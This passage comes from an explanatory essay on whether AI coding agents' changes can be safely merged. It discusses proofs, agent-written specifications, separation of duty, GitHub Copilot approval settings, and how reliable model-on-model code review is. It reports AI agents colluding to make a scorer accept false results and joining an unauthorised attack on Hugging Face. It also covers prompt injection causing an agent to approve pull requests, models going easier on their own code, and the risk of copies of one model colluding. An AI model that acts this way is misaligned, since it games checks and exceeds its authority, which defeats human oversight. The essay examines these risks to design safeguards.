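Here write(s, d) is the date d in the format that supplier s uses. The proof covers every date, not just the few that a test checks. An agent could not produce it if it had special-cased the text in the failing test or made the parser read the day first for every supplier.

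Necula's own, more modest policies required code to read only valid memory and respect data types, but did not require its results to be correct. One application was the packet filter, a small program that runs inside the kernel and picks out network traffic. An existing system kept such filters safe by banning loops and checking each use of memory as the filter ran. Necula's filters did not need those run-time checks and were ten times faster.

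### Combining proofs with other evidence

A merge usually depends on several guarantees, and a proof may supply only one. The parser patch needs a successful build and a maintainer's approval as well as correct dates. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, proposes a way to calculate which existing evidence is enough for a given change. The inputs are a set R of obligations, which are the properties the change must preserve, a set E of available evidence, such as test results and proofs, and a list of rules for combining evidence. Let Cn(S) be everything that follows by these rules from a selection S of the evidence. The selection is sufficient if

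R ⊆ Cn(S).

The cheapest sufficient selection is the assurance envelope. If no selection is sufficient, the system reports that the obligations lack support.

Goswami tried the method on records from earlier work by coding agents. For one Rust program, a local change needed two pieces of evidence, and a change that also affected sequences of events needed a third. Another Rust program had failed the check on sequences, so the method correctly found no envelope for changes that affected them. In a third case, concluding that no invalid action could take effect required knowing both that the system detected invalid actions and that its decision controlled what went through.

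In a larger trial on 249 artificial graphs of evidence and rules, Goswami compared the method with a simpler one that treats each piece of evidence as enough on its own, even where a rule requires several together. The simpler method wrongly reported full support in 135 of 267 tasks. Because it always fails where such a rule matters, that figure depends on how many of these rules Goswami put into the graphs and does not estimate how often real teams make the mistake. Goswami's method had median times below 20 milliseconds for 500 pieces of evidence, but on three graphs with many alternative routes to each conclusion, the program reached the one-minute limit before proving it had found the cheapest selection.

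Testing whether R ⊆ Cn(S) is pure enforcement, and a short program can do it. But people must supply the obligations and the rules. If nobody at the payments company lists "dates from other suppliers stay the same" as an obligation, the bad parser fix could have a complete envelope. The method also does not verify any code itself, and Goswami has not tested whether agents do better work with the selected evidence.

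### AI-written proofs about software

Verified software has stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). In 1997, Necula doubted that the method would scale to realistic programs unless compilers could generate the proofs. AI systems have now removed much of this obstacle. In the 2026 experiment, researchers gave whole lemmas about software to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, and let it write complete proofs for the proof checker Coq however it chose. It did better than earlier systems built specially to guide a model through a proof.

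Other results from 2026 support this. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and repeatedly repairs the code and proof in response to the verifier's errors. It verified 725 of the 782 tasks in a standard benchmark (92.7%), 6.5 percentage points more than the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler to the proof language Lean in six weeks. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents improved the performance of Lean functions and applications while a machine checked that the results were correct.

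Porting and optimisation suit this approach well because the existing program provides a standard of correctness. But most work in a repository starts from an issue in plain language, so somebody has to turn the request into a formal specification first. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They built a formal specification and a verified fix for each of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the issues with different kinds of help, using three verification tools, and scored its patches with tests hidden from the model.

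| Help given to the agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with a specification that the agent writes | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The agent gained nothing from writing its own specification and verifying its code against it. Being given a correct specification helped a great deal, and only part of the benefit came from showing the agent where to look. The main difficulty is writing a correct specification, since the same model could usually write the code and the proof once it had one. The top figures are probably higher than a company could expect in practice, because an AI system wrote the correct specifications after seeing the accepted fix and its tests, which a company with a new bug would not have. Ma and colleagues did screen the specifications for hints about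 the fix.

Ma and colleagues also verify a version of the fix in the verification tool's own language, not the Python patch itself, and use AI judges to decide whether the two match. Proof-carrying code avoids this gap because Necula's consumer derives the formula from the exact machine code it will run. Ma and colleagues also replace the unchanged functions that the fix calls with assumptions, which they test but do not prove. A merge pipeline that copied this design could require a valid proof, but it would still depend on a judgement that the proof was about the right code.

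### When the agent writes the specification

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. One issue in *SWE-Proof* concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires the frame to contain every point, and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, code that made the frame a hundred times too large could still have been proved correct. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people meant by an informal request.

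A specification can also require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns zero passes. They also rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes Dafny programs, and ran it on simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones stated no condition on the result. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. For most programs, the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program finishes.

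The system's prompt probably explains much of this, because its worked example also had no condition on the result. The finding is therefore better evidence about what "verified" can mean than about what the model can do. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose conditions never mention the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests may account for some failures.

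In *SWE-Proof*, the agent had to write specifications for the 500 issues, and between 46.0% and 61.4% of these passed an audit by AI reviewers, depending on the verification tool. The most common fault, found in 37% to 52% of specifications, was covering only part of the behaviour that the issue called for. Only 3% to 6% let faulty code through in the functions they did cover.

This pattern limits what automatic checks on specifications can achieve. A pipeline can require a specification to reject both the old, faulty code and slightly altered versions of the new code, as Ma and colleagues did when they built their benchmark. But these checks test the conditions that a specification contains, where agents seldom go wrong, and cannot detect a function that the specification omits.

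In proof-carrying code, the consumer writes the policy and the producer writes the proof. If an agent writes both, even a perfect proof shows only internal consistency, meaning that two pieces of the agent's own work agree. This also goes against the purpose of E4, because the agent sets the standard for its own code. The specification therefore belongs with the control files. An agent may draft it, but a person has to approve it before a proof against it counts towards a merge. For the date parser, that person would read one line instead of a patch, and would need to know which suppliers write the month first.

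## Who counts as the second person when an agent writes the change?

Suppose the parser patch has passed its tests, and the payments company requires one approval before it merges. Rule C3 requires people to certify that the permission list satisfies separation of duty, so that no single party can both write a change and approve it. When employees wrote the code, the company could easily apply this rule by barring the author from approving the change. Now a program writes the patch on a developer's instructions, and the company has to decide whether that developer counts as the patch's reviewer or its author.

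### Accounts and the people behind them

Rule E3 requires the system to authenticate every user, and E2 attaches each permission to a user. In practice, both rules apply to accounts. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the audit log records the developer as the author of everything the agent did. If the developer may approve colleagues' work, the agent may too. A prompt injection could then cause the agent to approve someone else's pull request, and the log would show a human review that never took place.

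Giving the agent its own account corrects the log and lets the company write narrower permissions, but it also lets the developer approve the agent's change if the system only checks that the author and approver have different accounts. The developer chose the task, wrote the instructions and perhaps corrected the first drafts, so they are in effect approving their own change, and a dishonest developer could divert payments without an accomplice.

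A better test looks at who is behind each account. Let d(a) be the person who directed account a in this piece of work. For someone acting personally, that is the account's owner, and for an agent it is whoever gave it the task. An approval by account b of a patch from account a should count only if

d(a) ≠ d(b).

| Who opens the pull request | Who approves it | Different accounts? | Different people? |
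|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, under the developer's account | The developer | No | No |
| The agent, under its own account | The developer who gave it the task | Yes | No |
| The agent, under the developer's account | A second agent that the developer set up | Yes | No |
| The agent, under its own account | A maintainer who had no part in the task | Yes | Yes |

Comparing accounts only stops developers from approving patches submitted from their own accounts. The case with two agents comes up in *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor. A support reply explains that GitHub stops one account from both opening and approving a pull request, but accepts two accounts even when one user's automations control both. The user who asked only wanted small documentation changes to merge unattended. A second account for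 one person was an irregularity in 1987, but a developer with a coding agent now often has one as a normal part of their setup.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

To apply the better test, a platform has to know who gave the agent its task. GitHub knows this for its Copilot agent because it runs the agent itself. In July 2025, while the agent was in preview, GitHub did not let people who assigned an issue to Copilot approve the resulting pull request if the repository required approvals. By May 2026, GitHub let the requester approve but did not count that approval toward the required number, so someone else still had to approve. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states the same rule.

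The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. As documented, it also covers only the person who asked for the pull request, but anyone with write access can direct Copilot's later edits by commenting. A colleague who guides the agent through several rounds of changes and then approves the result is closer to a co-author than an independent reviewer.

GitHub also separates writing code from running it. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. The repository's workflows, which run the tests and may have access to secrets such as passwords, do not start on Copilot's changes until a person allows them. This is still the default, but administrators have been able to waive the requirement since 13 March 2026, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced. GitHub's reason was that the wait delays test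 results. With the requirement waived, a merge still needs approval, but code that nobody has read can run with whatever access the workflows have. That seems reasonable for the payments company if the workflow only runs tests and has no access to secrets, but not if it can also deploy the service.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub made a larger change by letting administrators count reviews by Copilot, which can also review pull requests, toward the required number of approvals. In August 2025, GitHub had documented that Copilot's reviews always left a comment and never an approval, so they did not count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the new setting, which is off by default. A large company can keep it off everywhere or let its divisions decide. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If anyone pushes new commits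 after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval and someone has to request another review.

### Copilot's approval of Copilot's patches

Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic code review to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. As of September 2026, GitHub's code review guide did not cover whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the patch. According to the guide, Copilot's approval satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". The reviewer also has its own account name, so a check that compares the author's account with the approver's might not block self-approval. A company that turns on Copilot approvals should assume that Copilot can approve its own patches until a trial in a spare repository shows otherwise.

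If such approvals do count, the developer could ask Copilot for the parser fix, get Copilot's approval and merge the patch. The change would reach the default branch without anyone else having seen it, even though the developer's own approval would not have counted. Copilot's code review and coding agent can also work on the same patch in turn. A button on GitHub passes a review comment to the coding agent, which can then commit a correction to the pull request.

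A second party must also be independent of the first. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot reads its custom review instructions from the branch under review so that teams can test changes to them before merging. Whoever writes a patch can therefore also edit the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. GitHub avoids this problem for code owners files by reading them from the target branch. The payments company could reduce the risk by excluding instruction files, like other control files, from the paths that Copilot may approve.

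The review settings also need protection under rule E4, which keeps anyone who runs a procedure from changing its permission lists. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that an app with the right administration permission can change a repository's review settings, such as how thorough reviews are and whether they use custom instructions. An app that a coding agent works through should therefore not have that permission. The same update added fields that identify Copilot's reviews, so a company could write a check that requires at least one human approval.

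### L3M and authority that only narrows

GitHub added separation of duty to a platform designed for human authors. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system from Amazon that builds the principle into the program that runs the agents. The researchers wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof language, so they could prove properties of the running code itself.

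Each agent has a grant, which lists what it may read, change and contact. A person writes the first grant. An agent may start child agents and give them grants, but never extend its own. If g(x) is the grant of agent x, the system creates a child c of parent p only if

g(c) ≤ g(p),

meaning that the child receives no permission that the parent lacks. The system refuses a wider request outright instead of trimming it. Applying the condition at every level bounds each agent by the first grant, with one adjustment: children also receive access to their ancestors' own branches and mailboxes, which the stored grants do not list. A spending limit works similarly. An agent allowed 100 model calls might lend 30 to one child and 50 to another, leaving at most 20 for itself.

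L3M also separates writing from running. An agent may edit a Makefile, which is a file of instructions for building software, but only a person can approve it. The system then computes a hash of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the hash where no agent can write. Before each run, it compares the stored hash with the current files:

run only if hash(current files) = hash(approved files).

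The approval is tied to exact bytes, so any edit, even to a single character, cancels it. The approval cannot show that the person read those bytes carefully, and it does not cover files that the build reaches in other ways.

The proofs cover individual checks. For example, they show that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts, that no agent grants authority to itself, and that under default settings a call always goes to review if nobody can undo it and no permission limits its reach. The proofs depend on a lot of other software, including the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and Git, and on a person having written a sensible first grant. If that person later widens a grant, the bound on the whole tree no longer holds. An agent with an unrestricted command line, the widest permission, could edit its own grant, and only the review of that command could stop it. Eisenach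 and colleagues argue that the checks combine into a secure whole, but they have not proved it.

The paper also states that L3M does not show that a patch is correct. L3M can therefore enforce E2 and E4 for agents more strictly than GitHub does, but it leaves C5 to whoever accepts the code.

### What auditors ask for

Many companies require a second approval because they have promised one to auditors or customers. The three standards they cite most often are less specific than the promise. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties need to be separated among individuals and to set access permissions accordingly, but does not mention code review. An optional addition to another control, CM-5, requires two qualified individuals to approve and carry out changes to whatever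 components the organisation selects.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, includes a control on separating conflicting duties and another on putting changes through a formal procedure. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, gives designing, implementing and reviewing code as an example of work that may need dividing. For small organisations, which may struggle to do this, it suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision instead.

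A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of a service company's controls. Its criteria require the company to authorise, test and approve changes to software, and to consider separation of duty when it gives people access. The criteria do not set a number of reviewers. The auditor tests the controls that the company says it has, so the test depends heavily on how the company words them.

All three standards predate coding agents that open their own pull requests, and their assumption that a human writes the change is mostly unstated. AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, but its explanatory text allows an organisation to divide functions among different individuals or roles, so a company could argue that a reviewing agent fills a separate role. However, the purpose given in the same text is to make abuse harder without collusion, and a developer who directs one agent and relies on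 another for approval would not need to collude with anyone. On that reading, a model's approval may be useful evidence about a change, but the model does not count as the second individual.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for German software teams, makes a similar point about GitHub's new setting. A rule that requires one approval counts approvals without checking whether a second person has read the code. Cornelißen advises teams to check whether their own documents promise "a second developer", "a second person", "an independent reviewer" or just "an approval", and to ask the auditor before turning the setting on. If the payments company has promised a second developer, it would break that promise even if GitHub showed the requirement as met.

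### The cost of a second person

People review code more slowly than agents write it. If an agent opens 30 pull requests in an afternoon and each takes 20 minutes to read carefully, a colleague needs ten hours to read them all. Eisenach and colleagues argue that work can grow only if people are not involved in every step, because human attention does not scale as models and code do.

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, describe how the human role shrinks as agents gain autonomy. A person approves each set of changes when the agent only proposes edits, but approves only the finished result, such as a pull request, when the agent works alone. At the highest level of autonomy, people approve only exceptions and the policies that govern the agent. This last arrangement resembles Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, but it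 is safe only for changes that a program can check completely, and a merge pipeline cannot check code in general that thoroughly.

Others propose that a model do most of the review and people handle the difficult cases. GitHub (2026) released a version of this in October for the commands an agent proposes to run. A model approves the commands it classifies as clearly safe, and the user decides on the rest. That user is normally the person directing the agent, so this guards against accidents but does not add a second party.

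L3M has a more elaborate version, which Eisenach and colleagues tested on 37 command-line tasks. A reviewing model judges a risky call, the agent can defend the call or choose a safer tool, and the system asks a person only if the two models still disagree. In the test, they still disagreed on 2.4% of reviewed calls. Only shell commands were reviewed, and they made up about a quarter of all calls, so a person would have had to decide roughly six calls in every thousand. Each review took about 2.6 extra model calls and typically added 8.6 seconds. Success rates did not change significantly, but the researchers had set the answer to every disagreement in advance instead of asking people. The results indicate how much human time the method could save, but not whether the calls that the models agreed on were safe.

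Removing the shell altogether, so that nothing needed review, reduced the agent's performance more. The share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 41.7% to 27.0%.

Cornelißen gives the best practical case for letting a model approve pull requests. A bot that updates software libraries may open thirty a week, and eventually the person responsible approves them without reading them. A model that reads the changes is then the better reviewer. Model approval also helps people who work alone and have switched off the approval rule, and teams that wait a day for a colleague in another time zone to approve one line.

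The library updates are an awkward example, however, because Copilot's review skips the files that list a program's libraries, according to GitHub's documentation, which Cornelißen also reports. An attacker would add a malicious library in those files. In the same documentation, GitHub recommends adding a human review to Copilot's. Even a careless colleague makes fraud harder, because a dishonest developer cannot be sure that the colleague won't look. If a model's approval is enough, the developer no longer has to worry about another person looking, however good the model is at finding faults.

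Cornelißen suggests using the path limits to let Copilot approve documentation, translations and tests, while people approve login code, payment code and library lists. This division is sensible except for the tests. Existing tests set the standard that other code must meet, so changes to them need a person's approval as much as changes to payment code do.

The company can also have employees who aren't developers check part of a change. In Clark and Wilson's purchase example, each employee saw a different part of the transaction. A second developer or a model reviewing the parser patch would have mostly the same information as the first developer. Someone in accounts who handles the supplier's invoices knows whether "03/04/2026" means 3 April, and could confirm it in a minute without reading any code.

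## Can one model check another's code?

If the payments company counts a model's approval toward a merge, as GitHub now allows, and that model did not write the patch, separation of duty works only under two conditions. The author and the checker must fail independently, so that one usually notices what the other has missed, and they must not conspire. Clark and Wilson's clerks had some independence because each saw a different part of a purchase, and Clark and Wilson simply assumed in 1987 that nobody conspired, but neither condition is safe to assume for two AI models.

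### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Let p be the probability that the author misses a particular flaw, and suppose the checker misses it with the same probability. Let r be the correlation between the two misses, which is 0 if one miss gives no information about the other and 1 if they always occur together. The probability that both miss the flaw is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each party scores 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so r is the probability of a joint miss minus p², all divided by p(1 − p). The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

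| Each party misses | Correlation | Both miss | Share of the author's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% |

Improving both models reduces joint misses less when their misses are correlated. When p falls from 10% to 1%, joint misses become 100 times rarer for an independent pair but only about 11 times rarer for a pair whose correlation stays at 0.5.

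Even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes. Engineers had proposed making software reliable by running several versions of a program and taking the majority's answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later study of the faults (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not do much to prevent shared failures. Using the same model with a new prompt as the reviewer is also a minor difference, so the reviewer may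 miss mistakes the model made when writing the code.

### Ten models reviewing one another's code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how well models recognise mistakes that a coding agent has already missed. They had ten models work through long series of programming requests and graded the results with hidden tests. They took 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run their own tests but could not see the hidden ones.

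Their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and three strict ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. A standard way to combine the two kinds of error is Youden's J:

J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1.

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that ignores the code scores 0, however strict it is.

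| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

At these rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patches at the payments company were wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 would approve 77 of them along with about 830 correct ones. That means 8.5% of the approved patches would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. GPT-6 Astra is stricter and would stop more of the wrong patches, but it would also stop so many correct ones that 9.7% of those it approved would be wrong, so its review would add almost no information.

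Running tests did not help much, because a reviewer that misunderstands a request writes tests with the same misunderstanding. The reviewers' tests ran the code in at least 94% of reviews, but the wrong implementation failed them and the correct one passed in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

Several models were also more lenient with their own code. The three GPT models each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations. Since the reviewers were not told who wrote the code, the most likely explanation is that a model more readily accepts code that resembles what it would have written. For four of the lenient reviewers, however, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

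Every wrong implementation contained a mistake its author had missed. This makes the test hard but relevant, since a second reviewer is there to catch such mistakes. The results do not give a value for r. A reviewer may miss 90% of these mistakes because it shares the author's blind spots or because they are hard for anyone to see, and Cuadron and Gupta did not have people review the same code for comparison. Models also wrote the specifications, which no person has reviewed yet.

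### A reviewer that rewrites the code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from review, at least in one direction. The study gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, with each model working alone, reviewing its own draft, or reviewing the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything, and had to submit either the unchanged draft or a new version as the final program.

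| Writer | Solved alone | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

Codex's drafts improved a good deal whether Codex or Claude reviewed them, so even review by the same model can help. Claude's drafts did not improve with either reviewer, and Codex's reviews made them worse. In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read by hand, helpful reviews tended to fix one detail, while harmful ones tended to discard a working design.

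Much of this pattern probably reflects how well each model writes programs. Claude solved slightly more problems alone than by reviewing Codex's drafts. In Clark-Wilson terms, the reviewer in this experiment is a second author, because it can replace the code and nobody checks the replacement. If the payments company copied this arrangement, it would need a second reviewer to check the first one's patch.

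Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), found that models often judge correct code to be faulty, and that asking them to explain their verdict and propose a fix can make this worse. This helps explain why a reviewer might rewrite good code. The payments company's reviewer should therefore be able to approve or reject a patch but not edit it.

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of separation. In one arrangement, an agent fixed a real software issue and an independent reviewer then inspected the result. This solved 11 of 19 tasks, while an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. The samples are small, the researchers cut the study short after seeing interim results, and every arrangement had the same 30 minutes, so reviewing left less time for the fix. Zhao and colleagues also point out that separating the roles is procedural and does not make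 the two judgements statistically independent.

### A different model or just another reading

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) looked more directly at whether two models miss different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. In the main comparison, two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

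The full counts allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the two models' misses. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were the same errors, and another 65 were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The excess corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, using the version of the formula for two parties with different miss rates. This estimate comes from two reviewers of planted errors, so it may not hold for an author and a checker.

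The mixed pair's advantage may also have little to do with combining two models. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The number of errors Claude found also ranged from 29 to 56 between runs, and the main comparison used one of the more favourable combinations of runs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives a similar warning about a comparison of two model families, because two runs of one design in the same research scored 15 and 20 out of 24. A test of whether adding a second model helps also needs to include two runs of the first model.

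The three main experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they set different tasks and gave reviewers different information. Xiang and colleagues used short, self-contained problems with complete statements, and the reviewer could solve the problem afresh without finding the flaw in the draft. Cuadron and Gupta used changes to whole repositories, and reviewers had to give a verdict. For nearly every model, the most common mistake in these changes was to break something the request had not mentioned. In Song's main comparison, reviewers saw only the finished work and not the request behind it. On code, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. Song did not test whether that difference was significant. The payments company's merges most resemble the repository changes, where the reviewers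 did worst.

### The case for replacing human reviewers

None of these experiments shows that people would review code better, and *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that for most changes they would not. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, but earlier research found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests for every change, at any hour. When agents write the code, Monperrus expects human review to become a formality, because the patches look plausible, the tests pass and careful reading takes too long. A company that insists on human approval would then have a long queue of changes awaiting review and little assurance about the ones it had approved.

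This is a serious argument, since the alternative to a model's approval is often a tired colleague's. But it is weaker as evidence that models can do the job. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence concerns how well agents write code or comment on it. Cuadron and Gupta found that models that complete most individual requests still could not tell good implementations from bad ones.

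Monperrus accepts that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and proposes that several reviewers, potentially based on different models, must all agree before a merge. Under this proposal, reviewers could also abstain when unsure. Requiring agreement lets fewer flaws through but also blocks more good code. It raises the share of merged code that is good only if each reviewer can tell good code from flawed code. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 both had to approve a patch and their verdicts were independent, the pair would accept about 17% of wrong implementations and 18% of correct ones, at the rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured.

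Even Monperrus keeps human reviewers for high-risk changes, for code where a named person must be legally accountable, and for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The last exception covers the payments company's date parser, because a reviewer can't tell from the repository whether an American supplier means March or April by "03/04/2026".

### An independent specification

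Zietsman (2026) argues that such cases are the main problem. A reviewer that has only the code can check whether it is consistent and follows conventions, but not whether it does what the company wanted. A reviewing model from another developer may miss different errors, but it has no more access to the company's intentions. The remedy is an executable specification, a set of required results that a program can check.

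Zietsman had models review small Python functions, each with one planted bug, five times per function and without a specification. Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time. Bugs that broke a professional convention were harder to catch. For example, Claude never noticed that a function for estimating interest rates used the wrong kind of interpolation for bond markets, and instead raised an unrelated concern.

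The last experiment used four reviewers from three model families. Three of them always missed a bug that had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude confidently defended the wrong figures. Gemini caught the bug every time, so using a different model helped in that case. All four missed a rule about which medical codes may serve as a main diagnosis, in all 20 reviews. Adding reviewers doesn't help with a flaw like that, because each one misses it nearly every time.

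The specifications caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman wrote them to target bugs whose location was already known. An accident in the second experiment is more informative. The functions' descriptions originally stated the conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against them, and Zietsman had to remove the conventions from the descriptions to test review without a specification.

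Larger experiments provide stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues found that a correct specification helped their agent a great deal, while one it wrote itself did not help. Cuadron and Gupta found that an agent completed 59% of 20-request projects on average, up from 51%, when it was told only that its work had failed an outside check and was allowed one repair. Naming the failed tests helped more. The message was useful because it came from tests the agent had neither seen nor written.

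Having a second model write those tests would not be an adequate substitute. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a specification alone, the test suites passed the developers' correct code only 30% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. If the payments company has to choose between a second model and an hour with someone who knows the suppliers, it should choose the hour and turn the answers into tests that the agent cannot edit. A second model can then look for problems the tests do not cover, such as confusing structure or an obvious security hole.

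### Would copies of a model conspire?

Collusion, unlike a shared blind spot, is deliberate. Assuming that people would not collude was a reasonable simplification because collusion is risky for them. An employee who proposes a fraud has to reveal it to a colleague who may refuse, report it or later confess, and both could lose their jobs or go to prison.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents cooperated without permission during a security test at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined records of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but these 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete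 as instructed, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false result. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer drawing on the investigators' data, quotes three agents that considered warning a person, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

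No agent in this incident was reviewing another's patch, and most of the agents on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat, so the incident does not show how often a reviewing model would collude. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behaviour. The incident does show that giving agents separate machines and tasks is not enough to make them separate parties.

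The formula for shared mistakes also applies to willingness to collude. Suppose, for illustration, that each party would go along with a harmful change in 1% of cases. If their choices are independent, both would go along in 0.01% of cases. With a correlation of 0.9, which seems possible for copies in similar circumstances, both would go along in about 0.9% of cases, 90 times as often. An agent willing to cheat also has good reason to expect that its copy is willing too, whereas an employee has to guess what a colleague will do.

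It is hard to see what would deter copies of the same model from colluding. They have no salary or reputation to lose, and a developer who retires the model punishes the honest copies along with the dishonest ones. The company can restrict communication between the author and reviewer, but not completely, because the reviewer has to read the patch. The remaining option is to choose a reviewer with different training and incentives, which is what Clark and Wilson meant by dividing work among people with conflicting motives.

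Wijk and colleagues had the same problem. They had too many records to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to analyse most of them. The analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not catch them lying, but could not rule it out and doubted they would have noticed.

### Choosing reviewers at random

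Clark and Wilson also recommended picking the people for each step at random. If a dishonest developer has one accomplice among ten possible reviewers, the accomplice gets the patch one time in ten. The draw must happen after the developer submits the patch, and the developer must not be able to withdraw the patch and resubmit it for another draw.

Choosing a reviewer at random from ten copies of one model gives almost none of this protection, because a patch that one copy would wrongly approve would probably get past the others too. A pool of models from different developers gives more protection, but random choice will sometimes pick a weak reviewer when a stronger one was available. It also won't catch honest mistakes that all the models share.

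For the payments company, random selection is more useful for deciding which patches a person reads. Suppose a model reviews every patch, and an employee who had no part in the work also reads a random 5% of them before they merge. If a developer submits one harmful patch, the employee probably won't read it. With 20 harmful patches, the chance that the employee reads at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The employee could still read a harmful patch without spotting the harm, so the company should sample more heavily from changes that affect where money goes and give the employee enough time to read them properly.

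## What can integrity checks on a codebase detect?

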